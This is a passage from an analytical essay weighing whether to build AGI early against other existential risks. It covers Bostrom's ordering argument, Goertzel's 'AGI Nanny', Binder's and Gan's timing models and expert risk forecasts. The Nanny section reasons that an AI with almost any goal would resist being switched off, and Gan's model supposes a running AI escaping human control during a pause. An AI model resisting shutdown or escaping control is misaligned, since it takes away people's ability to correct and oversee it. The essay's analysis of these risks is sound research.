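Yudkowsky's fallback plans in case he lost the race included survival stations in space and a store of AI research in Australia for the survivors of a nuclear war. In March 2000 he told a correspondent who hoped to prevent nanotechnological war that the task was hopeless in the long run. He advised holding the war off for at least a couple of years after nanotechnology had produced much faster computers, and getting those computers to four AI researchers, including himself. By July, in *Re: No nanotech before AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) thought nanotechnology might enter the economy gradually, which would probably be good. He still expected it to upset the military balance, and thought things would look much worse if it came within five years and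 nobody had AI code ready to run.

### Bostrom's order of arrival

In 2002 Nick Bostrom gave a more careful argument for reaching superintelligence before nanotechnology. It has four steps:

1. Superintelligence is dangerous, but humanity will have to face that danger at some point.
2. A superintelligence could reduce other dangers, including those from nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.
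4. So, other things being equal, it is better for superintelligence to come first.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 70% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and an 80% chance of surviving nanotechnology without its help, and that a superintelligence, once safely in place, would eliminate the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both unaided, and the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The argument therefore works even if superintelligence is the more dangerous technology, as it is here.

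The argument assumes that the order makes no difference to how dangerous superintelligence is. If nanotechnology came first and researchers used the extra years to raise the chance of surviving superintelligence from 70% to 90%, the total chance of survival would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the later arrival would be slightly better. Nanotechnology could also make things worse by hastening superintelligence without making it any safer. Yudkowsky wanted nanotechnology's fast computers because they would let him build an AI by brute force, with less understanding of how to design one.

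Bostrom returned to the argument in 2003 and concluded that the total risk would probably be lowest if humanity developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Those two aims conflict whenever care takes time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he still preferred superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, but he weighed this against the benefit of having more time to work out how to control it. By then he was arguing mainly about the order in which the technologies should arrive, which does not determine how fast any of them should be developed.

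Ray Kurzweil similarly argued in 2006 for friendly AI as a defence against self-replicating nanobots, and a film he released in 2010 depicts this scenario. Both he and Bostrom were describing an AI that is friendly to humans. Bostrom was also describing superintelligence, which could do much more than the roughly human-level AGI that Goertzel hoped to build first.

### What protection would require

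An AGI might protect people in several ways, and these need very different amounts of power.

Giving advice is the least demanding way an AGI could help protect against these threats. A system that only answers questions could tell a government which experiments to restrict or which supplies to store, but the government would have to believe the advice and act on it. Scientists warned about pandemics for years before 2020, but many countries still ran short of masks when COVID-19 spread.

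An AGI could also speed up the development of defences. Bostrom expected a dangerous period between the first self-replicating weapons and adequate defences against them, and he thought a superintelligence would shorten it. If human researchers needed ten years to find a defence, an AI that made research ten times faster would cut this to one. The AI could also speed up the development of the weapons, unless someone held that research back.

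Some parts of the work are also hard to speed up. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, after months of trials and manufacturing. An AGI that only designed vaccines would have saved two days at most. To save months, it would have had to make factories more productive, or predict a vaccine's effects so reliably that regulators could accept shorter trials.

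To detect someone making a pathogen through surveillance, an AGI might need records from laboratories and DNA suppliers, and perhaps private messages. Police or soldiers would then have to act on its findings, unless the AGI controlled machines that could. An AGI might also help governments negotiate treaties and check compliance, but a treaty does little about a government that refuses to sign unless somebody can force it to comply.

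Goertzel thought small groups would be able to cause increasing harm with less money and skill. Advice and better vaccines would reduce that harm, but preventing it would require monitoring almost every laboratory and being able to intervene in any of them. An AGI with that much power would have to be very safe, so Premise 4 is easiest to accept for more limited help.

### The AGI Nanny

Goertzel tried to describe a system that could hold such powers safely. He mentioned an "AGI Nanny" in his 2010 essay on the Scary Idea and set out the proposal in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011).

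The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans exceed apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control robot factories, self-driving cars and a vast number of robots. Its designers would give it the goals of helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened this work. They would build in strong inhibitions against changing those goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

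The plan was meant to give people time to work on Friendly AI under the Nanny's protection. Goertzel considered the objection that they might solve the problem after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. "A little patience is a virtue!" he replied, since nobody would die in the meantime if the Nanny worked well. This is a surprising answer from someone who had compared holding back AGI to killing his grandmother, but he was willing to wait two centuries for superintelligence provided that a weaker AGI kept everyone safe until then.

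The case for the Nanny depends heavily on the claim that it would be much easier to build than a reliably friendly superintelligence. But according to LessWrong's *nanny ai* entry, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in a paper that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

Goertzel was probably right that his design avoids one of the hardest of these problems. The Nanny would not improve itself radically, so its designers would not need to prove that its goals survive thousands of rewrites. But they would still have to specify the goals correctly. To obey the inhibition about majorities, for example, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of. Some of its instructions might also conflict, and somebody would have to tell it when to make an exception. For instance, it would have to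 prevent technologies that could interfere with its work, but it would also have to surrender power to a more intelligent AI, which is one such technology.

Goertzel himself called the problem of misunderstood goals a tough one "without a perfect solution." He suggested instructing the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it was misinterpreting its goals, but noted that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He also imagined someone spotting a fatal flaw just after the Nanny had taken control, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his whole answer to that was "Oops." He advised getting a feel for how such a system behaved before giving it much power.

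Goertzel was less worried that the Nanny would seize power for itself, because he saw greed and corruption as features of human psychology. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and so not to a Nanny without rivals. But even without rivals, a Nanny whose goal was to cure disease would have a reason to resist being switched off, even if ruling was not one of its goals, because it could cure disease only while it was running.

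Goertzel was more doubtful about fixed goals in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He expected superintelligent AGIs to abandon their explicit goals as they modified themselves, and thought that attempts to stop an intelligence from developing in certain directions would fail. The Nanny would be less intelligent than these systems and would modify itself less, but he had proposed that it keep the same goals for up to 200 years while responsible for the whole world.

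Another problem would be installing the Nanny, which Goertzel acknowledged would take something like a world government. Either one party would impose it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more closely than they did at the time. He thought cooperation would become much easier once leaders understood the dangers of new technology.

Five months later, Goertzel and Pitt argued that an international ban on AGI was very unlikely to work. They wrote that such agreements are hard to reach and enforce even for obvious threats like nuclear weapons, and that a country could develop AGI in secret more easily than it could test a bomb. This argument is hard to reconcile with the Nanny proposal, because states that could agree to hand a machine control over their laboratories could presumably agree to restrict some of the research themselves. The Nanny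 would be better at enforcing an agreement, but governments would have to reach one first.

Alternatively, one group could take power on its own. One reader replied that several competing AGIs would probably appear at about the same time, and the Nanny might not be the strongest. Goertzel considered the risk that the Nanny's developers would secretly program it to obey only them. He suggested that fear might deter them, because anyone who suspected such a trick might capture and torture them for the password. He also recommended an open, democratic project, though this would show competitors how to build an AGI.

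He claimed only that the Nanny might be better than the alternatives, not that it would be safe. He called the idea odious and said it irritated him. In his abstract for *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he even allowed for a version that would prevent superintelligence forever. Such a Nanny might protect humanity from other technologies, but it would also prevent the future he wanted humanity to survive for.

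### Yudkowsky's reversal

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, realised what they would have done if built, and concluded that he had been planning to destroy the world. Until then, he had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity but assumed that a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he noticed the problem of Friendly AI, he had not really believed that he could fail.

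Goertzel described a slower change. He had the impression that Yudkowsky hoped in the Institute's early days to solve the problem himself fairly soon, and grew more cautious as he saw how hard it was. The two accounts are compatible, since the implications of a sudden realisation can take years to work out.

Yudkowsky had stopped believing that a powerful AI would be good without anyone working out how to make it so. Without that assumption, a careless AI project no longer offered a fair chance of rescue and would instead add another way for everyone to die. Nothing in his account suggests that he had come to fear nanotechnology less.

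In the comments beneath the essay, Shane Legg objected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who did the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that building AGI sooner was pointless without knowing that the result would be good.

The reply is right about an AGI that would certainly be hostile, but it is too strict in requiring us to know that the outcome would be good. An AGI with a two-thirds chance of being safe might still be worth building if the alternative were almost certain extinction. Premise 4 should therefore count both the protection a safe AGI would give and the chance that the AGI would be safe. When Yudkowsky reversed his position, he lowered his estimate of that chance for an AI built in a hurry, but the benefit of a safe one remained as large as before.

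In a chapter on AI and global risk, also published in 2008, he described a related error that he called the "giant cheesecake fallacy", in which someone reasons that a superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes and concludes that the future will be full of them. This reasoning doesn't explain why the superintelligence would want cheesecakes. An argument that AGI would stop engineered pathogens because it could has the same gap.

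### Protective technologies without AGI

Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If it is better for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, people can try to delay nanotechnology without speeding up AI. They can also develop defences that don't need AGI, which would make waiting for it less dangerous.

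The second approach suits pathogens particularly well. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous virus. Laboratories can look for new pathogens in sewage. Better ventilation removes viruses from indoor air, whether they came from nature or a laboratory. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccine factories in advance. Specialised AI could help design some of these defences, although AI may also help people make pathogens.

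Slowing the dangerous technologies is harder. Kurzweil proposed giving up only the most dangerous lines of research. In his 2011 article, Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce this without an AI Nanny, because regulators were slow and destructive technology kept getting cheaper. He also expected China and Russia to treat an American halt as an opportunity.

Yudkowsky observed in a 2008 chapter that a single group can speed up a desirable technology, while slowing a dangerous one takes the cooperation of most of its developers, and stopping it takes all of them. Goertzel's objection is therefore strong against a plan that depends on halting nanotechnology or biology, but weak against one that pays for air filters and vaccine research.

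Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 can still prefer these defences to an early AGI. To show that AGI is needed, Goertzel would have to argue that the defences can't reduce the danger enough while humanity waits. He came close to arguing this in 2010, when he suspected that unaided human minds might not be able to cope, but he did not compare particular defences with particular threats. His suspicion is more plausible for self-replicating nanotechnology, against which nobody has a tested defence, than for viruses, which doctors have long fought.

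### What became of the nanotechnology forecasts

Yudkowsky expected a nanotechnological war between 2003 and 2015, but it did not happen. In *The Plan to Singularity* he also gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 if progress continued at its current rate. By October 2026 nobody had built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described. Nanotechnology has other uses, such as the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, but these particles do not copy themselves.

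Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI unless someone intervened, but AI has since advanced much further than molecular assembly. If his plan to build AI first had succeeded on schedule, humanity would have faced superintelligence by 2010 to avoid a nanotechnology war that had still not happened sixteen years later. By his later judgement, humanity would probably not have survived superintelligence.

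The failed forecasts show how unreliable it is to set a deadline for AGI by guessing when another technology will arrive. Goertzel relied on such a guess when he claimed that something else would probably ruin humanity before theorists finished their work. The failed forecasts do not show that nanotechnology is impossible or that it would be harmless.

Engineered pathogens give premise 4 firmer support, because self-replicating biological agents already exist and people have tried to use them as weapons. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme until its last years. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo. The strain appears to have been a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody died. Aum came fairly close to what Goertzel had warned of, brilliant young scientists teaming up with terrorists. It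 failed through incompetence, and a similar group could succeed if the work becomes easier.

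## Weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of building

Premise 5 is that waiting adds more risk than it removes. Goertzel left this as a judgement, but anyone can calculate an answer from guesses about three things: how dangerous AGI is now, how quickly that danger would fall if people waited, and how likely other dangers are to destroy humanity in the meantime. In 2021 Damon Binder published a short model that combines them.

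### Binder's model

Binder imagines a superintelligent system that humanity can launch whenever it likes. If the launch goes well, the system protects humanity from every other danger for good. If it goes badly, it causes an existential catastrophe. The model uses three quantities:

- *h* is the background hazard, the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from everything except AGI.
- *S*(*t*) is the chance that humanity survives until time *t* without launching.
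- *p*(*t*) is the transition risk, the chance that a launch at time *t* ends in catastrophe.

To reach a good future, humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself. The chance of doing both is

*S*(*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting makes the first factor smaller and, if safety research is working, the second one larger. The background hazard reduces *S* at the rate *hS*. The whole expression therefore grows with time as long as

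(yearly fall in *p*) / (1 − *p*) > *h*.

Suppose launching AGI today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a year of research would cut this to 18%. Waiting would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, so it is worthwhile unless other dangers have more than about a 2.4% chance of destroying humanity during that year.

Binder then assumes that *p* falls at a constant proportional rate *k*, so that its yearly fall is *kp*. Waiting now helps as long as

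*k* × *p*/(1 − *p*) > *h*,

and the best moment to launch comes when the two sides are equal, at *p* = *h*/(*k* + *h*). For illustration, Binder took a transition risk that falls by 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year. Humanity should then launch once the risk from AGI is down to about 1%. He wrote that he was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

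The calculation assumes that the builder cares about humanity as a whole. A government that fears defeat in war will count its own destruction as part of *h*, even if most of humanity would survive. If it saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed, and *k* were still 10%, it would launch AGI once the risk had fallen to about 9%. Binder inferred that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the total risk, because it might make AGI safe enough for such a government while launching was still too risky for everybody else. This doesn't quite follow if the risk would have kept falling without the publication, since the government would then have launched a little later, at the same 9% risk. It could follow if the extra time would have let other countries prevent the launch.

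### Four worked cases

The cases below are illustrations, not estimates. Two start with a 10% risk from AGI, which suits someone who rejects the Scary Idea but takes the danger seriously, and two start at 95%, which is closer to the Institute's view. The critics' rates are 0.5% a year for both *k* and *h*, meaning that safety research achieves little and other technologies are fairly dangerous.

| AGI risk at the start | Yearly fall in that risk (*k*) | Background hazard (*h*) | Best wait | Chance of a good future if launched at once | Chance after waiting |
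|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | about 23 years | 90% | about 97% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | none | 90% | about 86% after ten years |
| 95% | 3% | 0.1% | about 113 years | 5% | about 86% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 128 years | 5% | about 26% |

If the risk from launching AGI starts at 10%, it has to fall to about 1%, which takes 23 years at Binder's rates. Humanity has a 97.7% chance of surviving the wait and then a 99% chance of surviving the launch, or about 97% overall.

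With the same 10% risk and the critics' rates, premise 5 is true. Under the formula, it is best to launch at any risk below 50%, and 10% is already far below that. Ten years of waiting would cut the risk from AGI only from 10% to 9.5%, with almost a 5% chance of some other catastrophe during those years.

In the third case, AGI built today would almost certainly kill everyone, but research makes steady progress and the world is otherwise fairly safe, so humanity should wait more than a century before building it.

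In the fourth case, waiting is still the better choice even if both of the critics' rates are assumed. A 26% chance of a good future is poor, but it is about five times the chance from launching at once. The reason is the term *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the odds of catastrophe. These odds are 19 to 1 at a 95% risk and 1 to 9 at a 10% risk. If *k* is 0.5%, a background hazard of about 0.06% a year is enough to justify an immediate launch at a 10% risk, but at a 95% risk the hazard would have to exceed 9.5% a year.

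So the starting risk matters at least as much as whether anyone can prove an AGI safe. Proof enters the formula only as a limit on how far *p* could eventually fall. Goertzel's doubts about the Scary Idea therefore supported his conclusion more than his doubts about proof did.

The model does support his argument against anyone who insists on near-certainty. In the first case, where the rates make waiting worthwhile, waiting until the risk from AGI is one in a million would take about 115 years. The chance of a good future would then be about 89%, slightly lower than if AGI were launched on the first day. Someone who accepts those figures should wait 23 years rather than hold out for a proof that takes a century.

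Nobody knows the rates, and published estimates of the risks differ widely. Suppose a builder facing a 10% risk thinks Binder's rates and the critics' rates are equally likely. A fixed wait of 23 years would then give about an 89% chance of a good future, slightly worse than launching at once. The best fixed wait is about seven years, which gives about a 91% chance. In practice, the builder could also check after a few years whether the research was making progress, and keep waiting only if it was.

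### What makes the risk fall

In Binder's model, the risk from AGI falls as the years pass, whatever else people are doing. Goertzel would have disputed this. He expected to learn how to make AGI safe by teaching and studying toddler-level systems. If that is the only way to learn, then banning such systems brings *k*, the rate at which the risk falls, close to zero. Each year of a ban would then add background hazard while barely reducing the risk from AGI. This is a good argument for building toddler-level systems but a weaker one for launching anything more powerful, because once those systems exist, time spent studying them does reduce the risk.

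*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. Gan's test for whether a month's pause is worthwhile has the same form as Binder's test and one that Nick Bostrom published in 2026. In Gan's model, the danger of waiting comes from the AI that the company is already running, which might escape human control on any day of the pause, and not from nanotechnology or pathogens. Gan therefore treats AI as partly a state risk, whereas Binder treats it purely as a transition risk.

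Gan's scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, the company developing it takes another 18 months to build one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that this period has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the company pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computers to safety work, the chance falls to 15%.

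Gan then changes two assumptions in favor of Goertzel's argument. Safety research becomes three times as productive as the systems grow more capable, and half of what researchers learn from the earliest system no longer applies to the last one. The best time to begin the pause then moves from the start to the tenth month, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27%, while pausing at the start reduces it to 30%. Studying more capable systems first helps, but most of the reduction comes from pausing at all.

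A pause can also come too late. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the total risk. By then the company's current AI is already very dangerous to run, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

All these figures depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan calls the paper's central unknown. Gan chose a value for it to fit another of the forecasting group's judgements, rather than measuring it. The scenario also starts with a powerful system for researchers to study. Nobody had one in 2010, so the result does not establish how much anyone could have learned from a pause then.

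### If something else ends the danger

Under Binder's constant background hazard, humanity's destruction is eventually certain unless someone launches the AGI. At 0.5% a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 139 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. Launching an AGI with any chance of sparing humanity is therefore better than waiting forever, even if it is 99% likely to kill everyone and will never get any safer.

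But this follows from the assumption that nothing except AGI can ever reduce the hazard. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation might pass through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. If humanity is in such a period, and the period will end without AGI, people can outlast the danger and then take as long as they like to make AGI safe, or never build it.

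Suppose the background hazard is 0.5% a year for a century and then drops to almost nothing. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is about 61%. In the fourth case, where AGI carries a 95% risk, waiting out the century is now far better than the 26% chance that the constant hazard allowed. In the second case, where the risk is 10%, launching at once gives a 90% chance of survival and is still the better choice unless the dangerous period ends within about 21 years. A time of perils therefore reverses the conclusion for someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous, but it does so for someone who thinks AGI is fairly safe only if the period is short.

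Binder also assumes that a successful launch removes every other danger. If it would remove only a fraction *f* of the background hazard, humanity would face the rest whether it launched or not, so *f* × *h* replaces *h* in the test. In the second case, an AGI that removed less than about a ninth of the hazard would no longer be worth launching immediately. An AGI that could police every laboratory would easily remove more than that. One that only designed vaccines might not, if most of the danger came from nuclear war.

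The model also treats the two risks as independent, which they probably aren't. A war between great powers would raise the background hazard and tempt each side to launch an AGI before it was ready. Competent governments would tend to lower both risks. And if AI systems weaker than AGI make pathogens easier to design, part of the background hazard comes from AI research, so slowing that research would reduce some of the risk of waiting.

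### Growth as a way out of danger

Some economists have argued that humanity can shorten the time of perils by developing technology faster. Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested in *Existential risk and growth* that humanity is now advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed the argument in a later paper with the same title.

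In the simplest model, the hazard depends only on humanity's level of technology. Technological progress is then like driving along a road below a crumbling cliff. A driver who parks under the cliff will eventually be hit by a rock. Driving faster reduces the time spent under each stretch, so the car is less likely to be hit before the road turns away. If the road never turns away, a rock will eventually hit the car at any speed.

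If the hazard over all future time adds up to *X*, the chance of survival is *e*^(−*X*). If humanity took a century to pass through the dangerous levels of technology, at a hazard of 0.2% a year, *X* would be 0.2 and the chance of survival would be about 82%. If technology advanced twice as fast, humanity would spend only 50 years at those levels, *X* would be 0.1 and the chance of survival would rise to about 90%.

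Stopping is the worst choice in this model, even if technology stops at a fairly safe level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

The paper argues that the risk of catastrophe can eventually fall because people become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer. Another dollar of consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption to avoid disaster. The risk first rises with new technology, then falls as safety spending outweighs the added danger. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that rises and then falls as a country gets richer. In the model, humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely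 only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

The effect is modest in the paper's own simulation, which assumes that the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

This gives Goertzel's argument some support, since it is a reason to think that standing still is itself dangerous. But premise 5 is about speeding up one technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the result holds only if everything speeds up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while the tools and policies that control it arrive on a fixed schedule, and humanity's chance of survival falls to zero. AGI resembles this example if safety research needs more years than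 a faster launch would allow.

The paper also finds that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing it sooner doesn't change the total transition risk. In Binder's terms, this is the case of an AGI whose *p* never falls. If extra time would make AGI safer, hurrying raises that total, and only the years of background hazard avoided can offset the increase.

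In a 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth faster than that rate still adds risk, and their conclusion doesn't show whether a given AGI project would be above or below it.

The Kuznets curve also depends on sensible policy as the danger grows. The model assumes a planner who weighs safety against consumption correctly, and the paper concedes that bad enough policy could overturn the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if society fixes the values of a very powerful AI before anyone realises that growth is increasing the risk, it may underestimate the danger and never take the precautions. A society that had already handed control to such an AI might be unable to increase safety spending later, as the model's planner always can.

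### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the danger will pass. In *High risk, low reward* he argues against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He argues that these beliefs are compatible only if the current period of high risk, the "time of perils", is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. Otherwise, something else will probably destroy the future they have saved.

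He works this out for a risk of 20% a century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of one century. To secure the long-term future, an AGI would likewise have to bring the risk down to almost nothing and keep it there, not just get humanity through the next pandemic.

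Thorstad considers three ways the period might end. Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so much so quickly. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

He takes the Kuznets curve more seriously but has two main objections to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. The first is that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the people who worry most about existential risk worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Spending on safety can require dangerous technology too. For example, equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The second objection is that countries have little reason to pay for safety that mostly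 benefits others, so they will probably spend too little.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands his criticism. They are partly right, because in that model better technology raises the hazard unless people give up a larger share of their possible consumption for safety. But the hazard still rises with consumption as well, and the model leaves open whether governments will spend enough, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner list among their caveats.

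In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most for premise 5, that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. He thought it raised too many difficult questions for one paper. His other criticisms support Goertzel a little, because if wisdom, wealth and space settlement will not end the danger soon, the background hazard may stay high as long as humanity lacks AGI, much as Binder assumes. But that is no evidence that AGI would end the danger, and Goertzel would still need a separate argument that it would lower the risk and keep it low.

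## What the estimates of AGI risk and other risks say

Since 2008, experts and forecasters have published guesses about the risk of catastrophe from AGI and from other causes, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate how fast research reduces the risk from AGI. Binder's test for whether to delay AGI requires all three figures.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, two years before Goertzel wrote about the Scary Idea, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants filled in an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers but not the number of respondents.

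Participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19%. For superintelligent AI it was 5%, the same as for nanotechnological weapons. The estimates were lower for wars of all kinds (4%), an engineered pandemic (2%), an accident with nanotechnology (0.5%), and a natural pandemic (0.05%).

These answers give Goertzel some support. Without the 5% for AI, the total falls to about 15%, or a background hazard of about 0.17% a year. The participants therefore thought that other dangers combined were about three times as likely as AI to cause human extinction. But more than a third of the non-AI risk came from nanotechnology, which has not developed as people then feared. Without it, the hazard is about 0.11% a year.

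The 5% for AI also combines the probability that somebody will build a superintelligence before 2100 with the probability that it would then kill everyone. A participant who answered 5% and thought there was an even chance of anyone building one must have put the second probability at 10%. Premise 5 is about the second probability, so the survey understates the figure the argument needs.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also warned about biases in how people judge probability. For example, people tend to give a larger total when a survey splits a danger into several named parts, as this one did.

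### Ord and the tournament of 2022

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that humanity has about a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He put nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, because either could kill a great many people and still leave survivors who could rebuild.

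In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. The participants spent four months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change each other's minds, and could win money for arguing persuasively. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

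| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which also reports that few participants changed their minds. People who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others.

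According to Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the Institute, skeptical participants thought it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others answered that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, and might need to succeed only once.

After the tournament, the Institute also asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. These figures are closer to what premise 5 requires, because they mostly exclude doubt about whether anyone will build AGI. They are still far below the near-certainty of the Scary Idea.

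In relative terms, the two groups disagreed most about engineered pathogens. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biorisk specialists answered the extinction question, so their 1% estimate is weak evidence. Many participants doubted that a government would want such a weapon, since it cannot aim a disease at an enemy and already has bombs. But several thought dangerous pathogens would become easier to create than to defend against. Ord's estimate is about three hundred times the superforecasters', although it covers a broader kind of disaster.

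The forecasts also provide a rough test of premise 3, which says that other technologies grow more dangerous over time. The superforecasters gave estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Subtracting their AI estimates from their totals gives a yearly chance of extinction from other causes of about 0.001% before 2030, 0.013% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.007% after 2050. Goertzel would have expected the steep early rise, but the yearly chance of a lesser catastrophe stays at about 0.1% until 2050 and then falls slightly. Subtracting medians is crude, so these figures support only the conclusion that the superforecasters probably expected the chance of extinction from other causes to grow from a very low level.

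AI researchers have given figures similar to those of the tournament's experts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, they asked about outcomes like human extinction in four slightly different ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other.

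### McAleese's comparison

McAleese used such estimates to work out whether humanity should want superintelligence to arrive earlier or later. The resulting paper, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is the fullest direct treatment of the question.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, though he called this number very uncertain. He chose a number between Ord's 10% and the 90% or more that he thought possible if nobody had done any safety research. He thought the chance must be higher than Ord's estimate because Ord had assumed that people would put serious effort into safety before anyone built such a system.

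He then guessed that each year of safety research would lower the risk by one percentage point, which implies that researchers would need about fifty years to solve the problem. He supposed that reasons for progress to speed up, such as a growing number of researchers, would roughly cancel out reasons for it to slow down, such as running out of easy problems. He argued that his guess only needed to be the right order of magnitude because the risks he was comparing differed so widely.

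McAleese relied mainly on Ord for the dangers of delay. He began with state risks, and put the total from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics at about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about three hundred times as much AI risk as the state risk it added. He thought humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk (his yearly figure implies a total of about 3%).

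Ord was more worried about new technologies. His estimates for engineered pandemics, other human-made dangers and unforeseen dangers add up to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese treated these non-AI dangers as transition risks, which each arrive with a particular invention, so Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence first applies to them.

McAleese left open whether hurrying AGI would reduce the total risk. He thought it might if the other technologies were more dangerous than AI or becoming more so, and that it might increase the risk if they were less dangerous or becoming less so. He preferred differential technological development, which would give more time without worsening the order in which the technologies arrive. If that proved impossible, he still thought one more year of delay might help, but not hundreds of years.

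McAleese's figures favour delay more strongly than this suggests. He compared the totals for the century, 8% and 10%, but the decision to wait depends on how much each risk changes during the wait. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, it comes to 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the one-point annual fall he expected in the risk from AI.

### The break-even for a ten-year delay

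Suppose that launching AGI today carries a 10% risk and that the background hazard is 0.08% a year. Humanity then has a 99.2% chance of surviving a ten-year delay. For the delay to pay, the chance of a safe launch has to rise from 90% to at least

90% ÷ 0.992 ≈ 90.7%.

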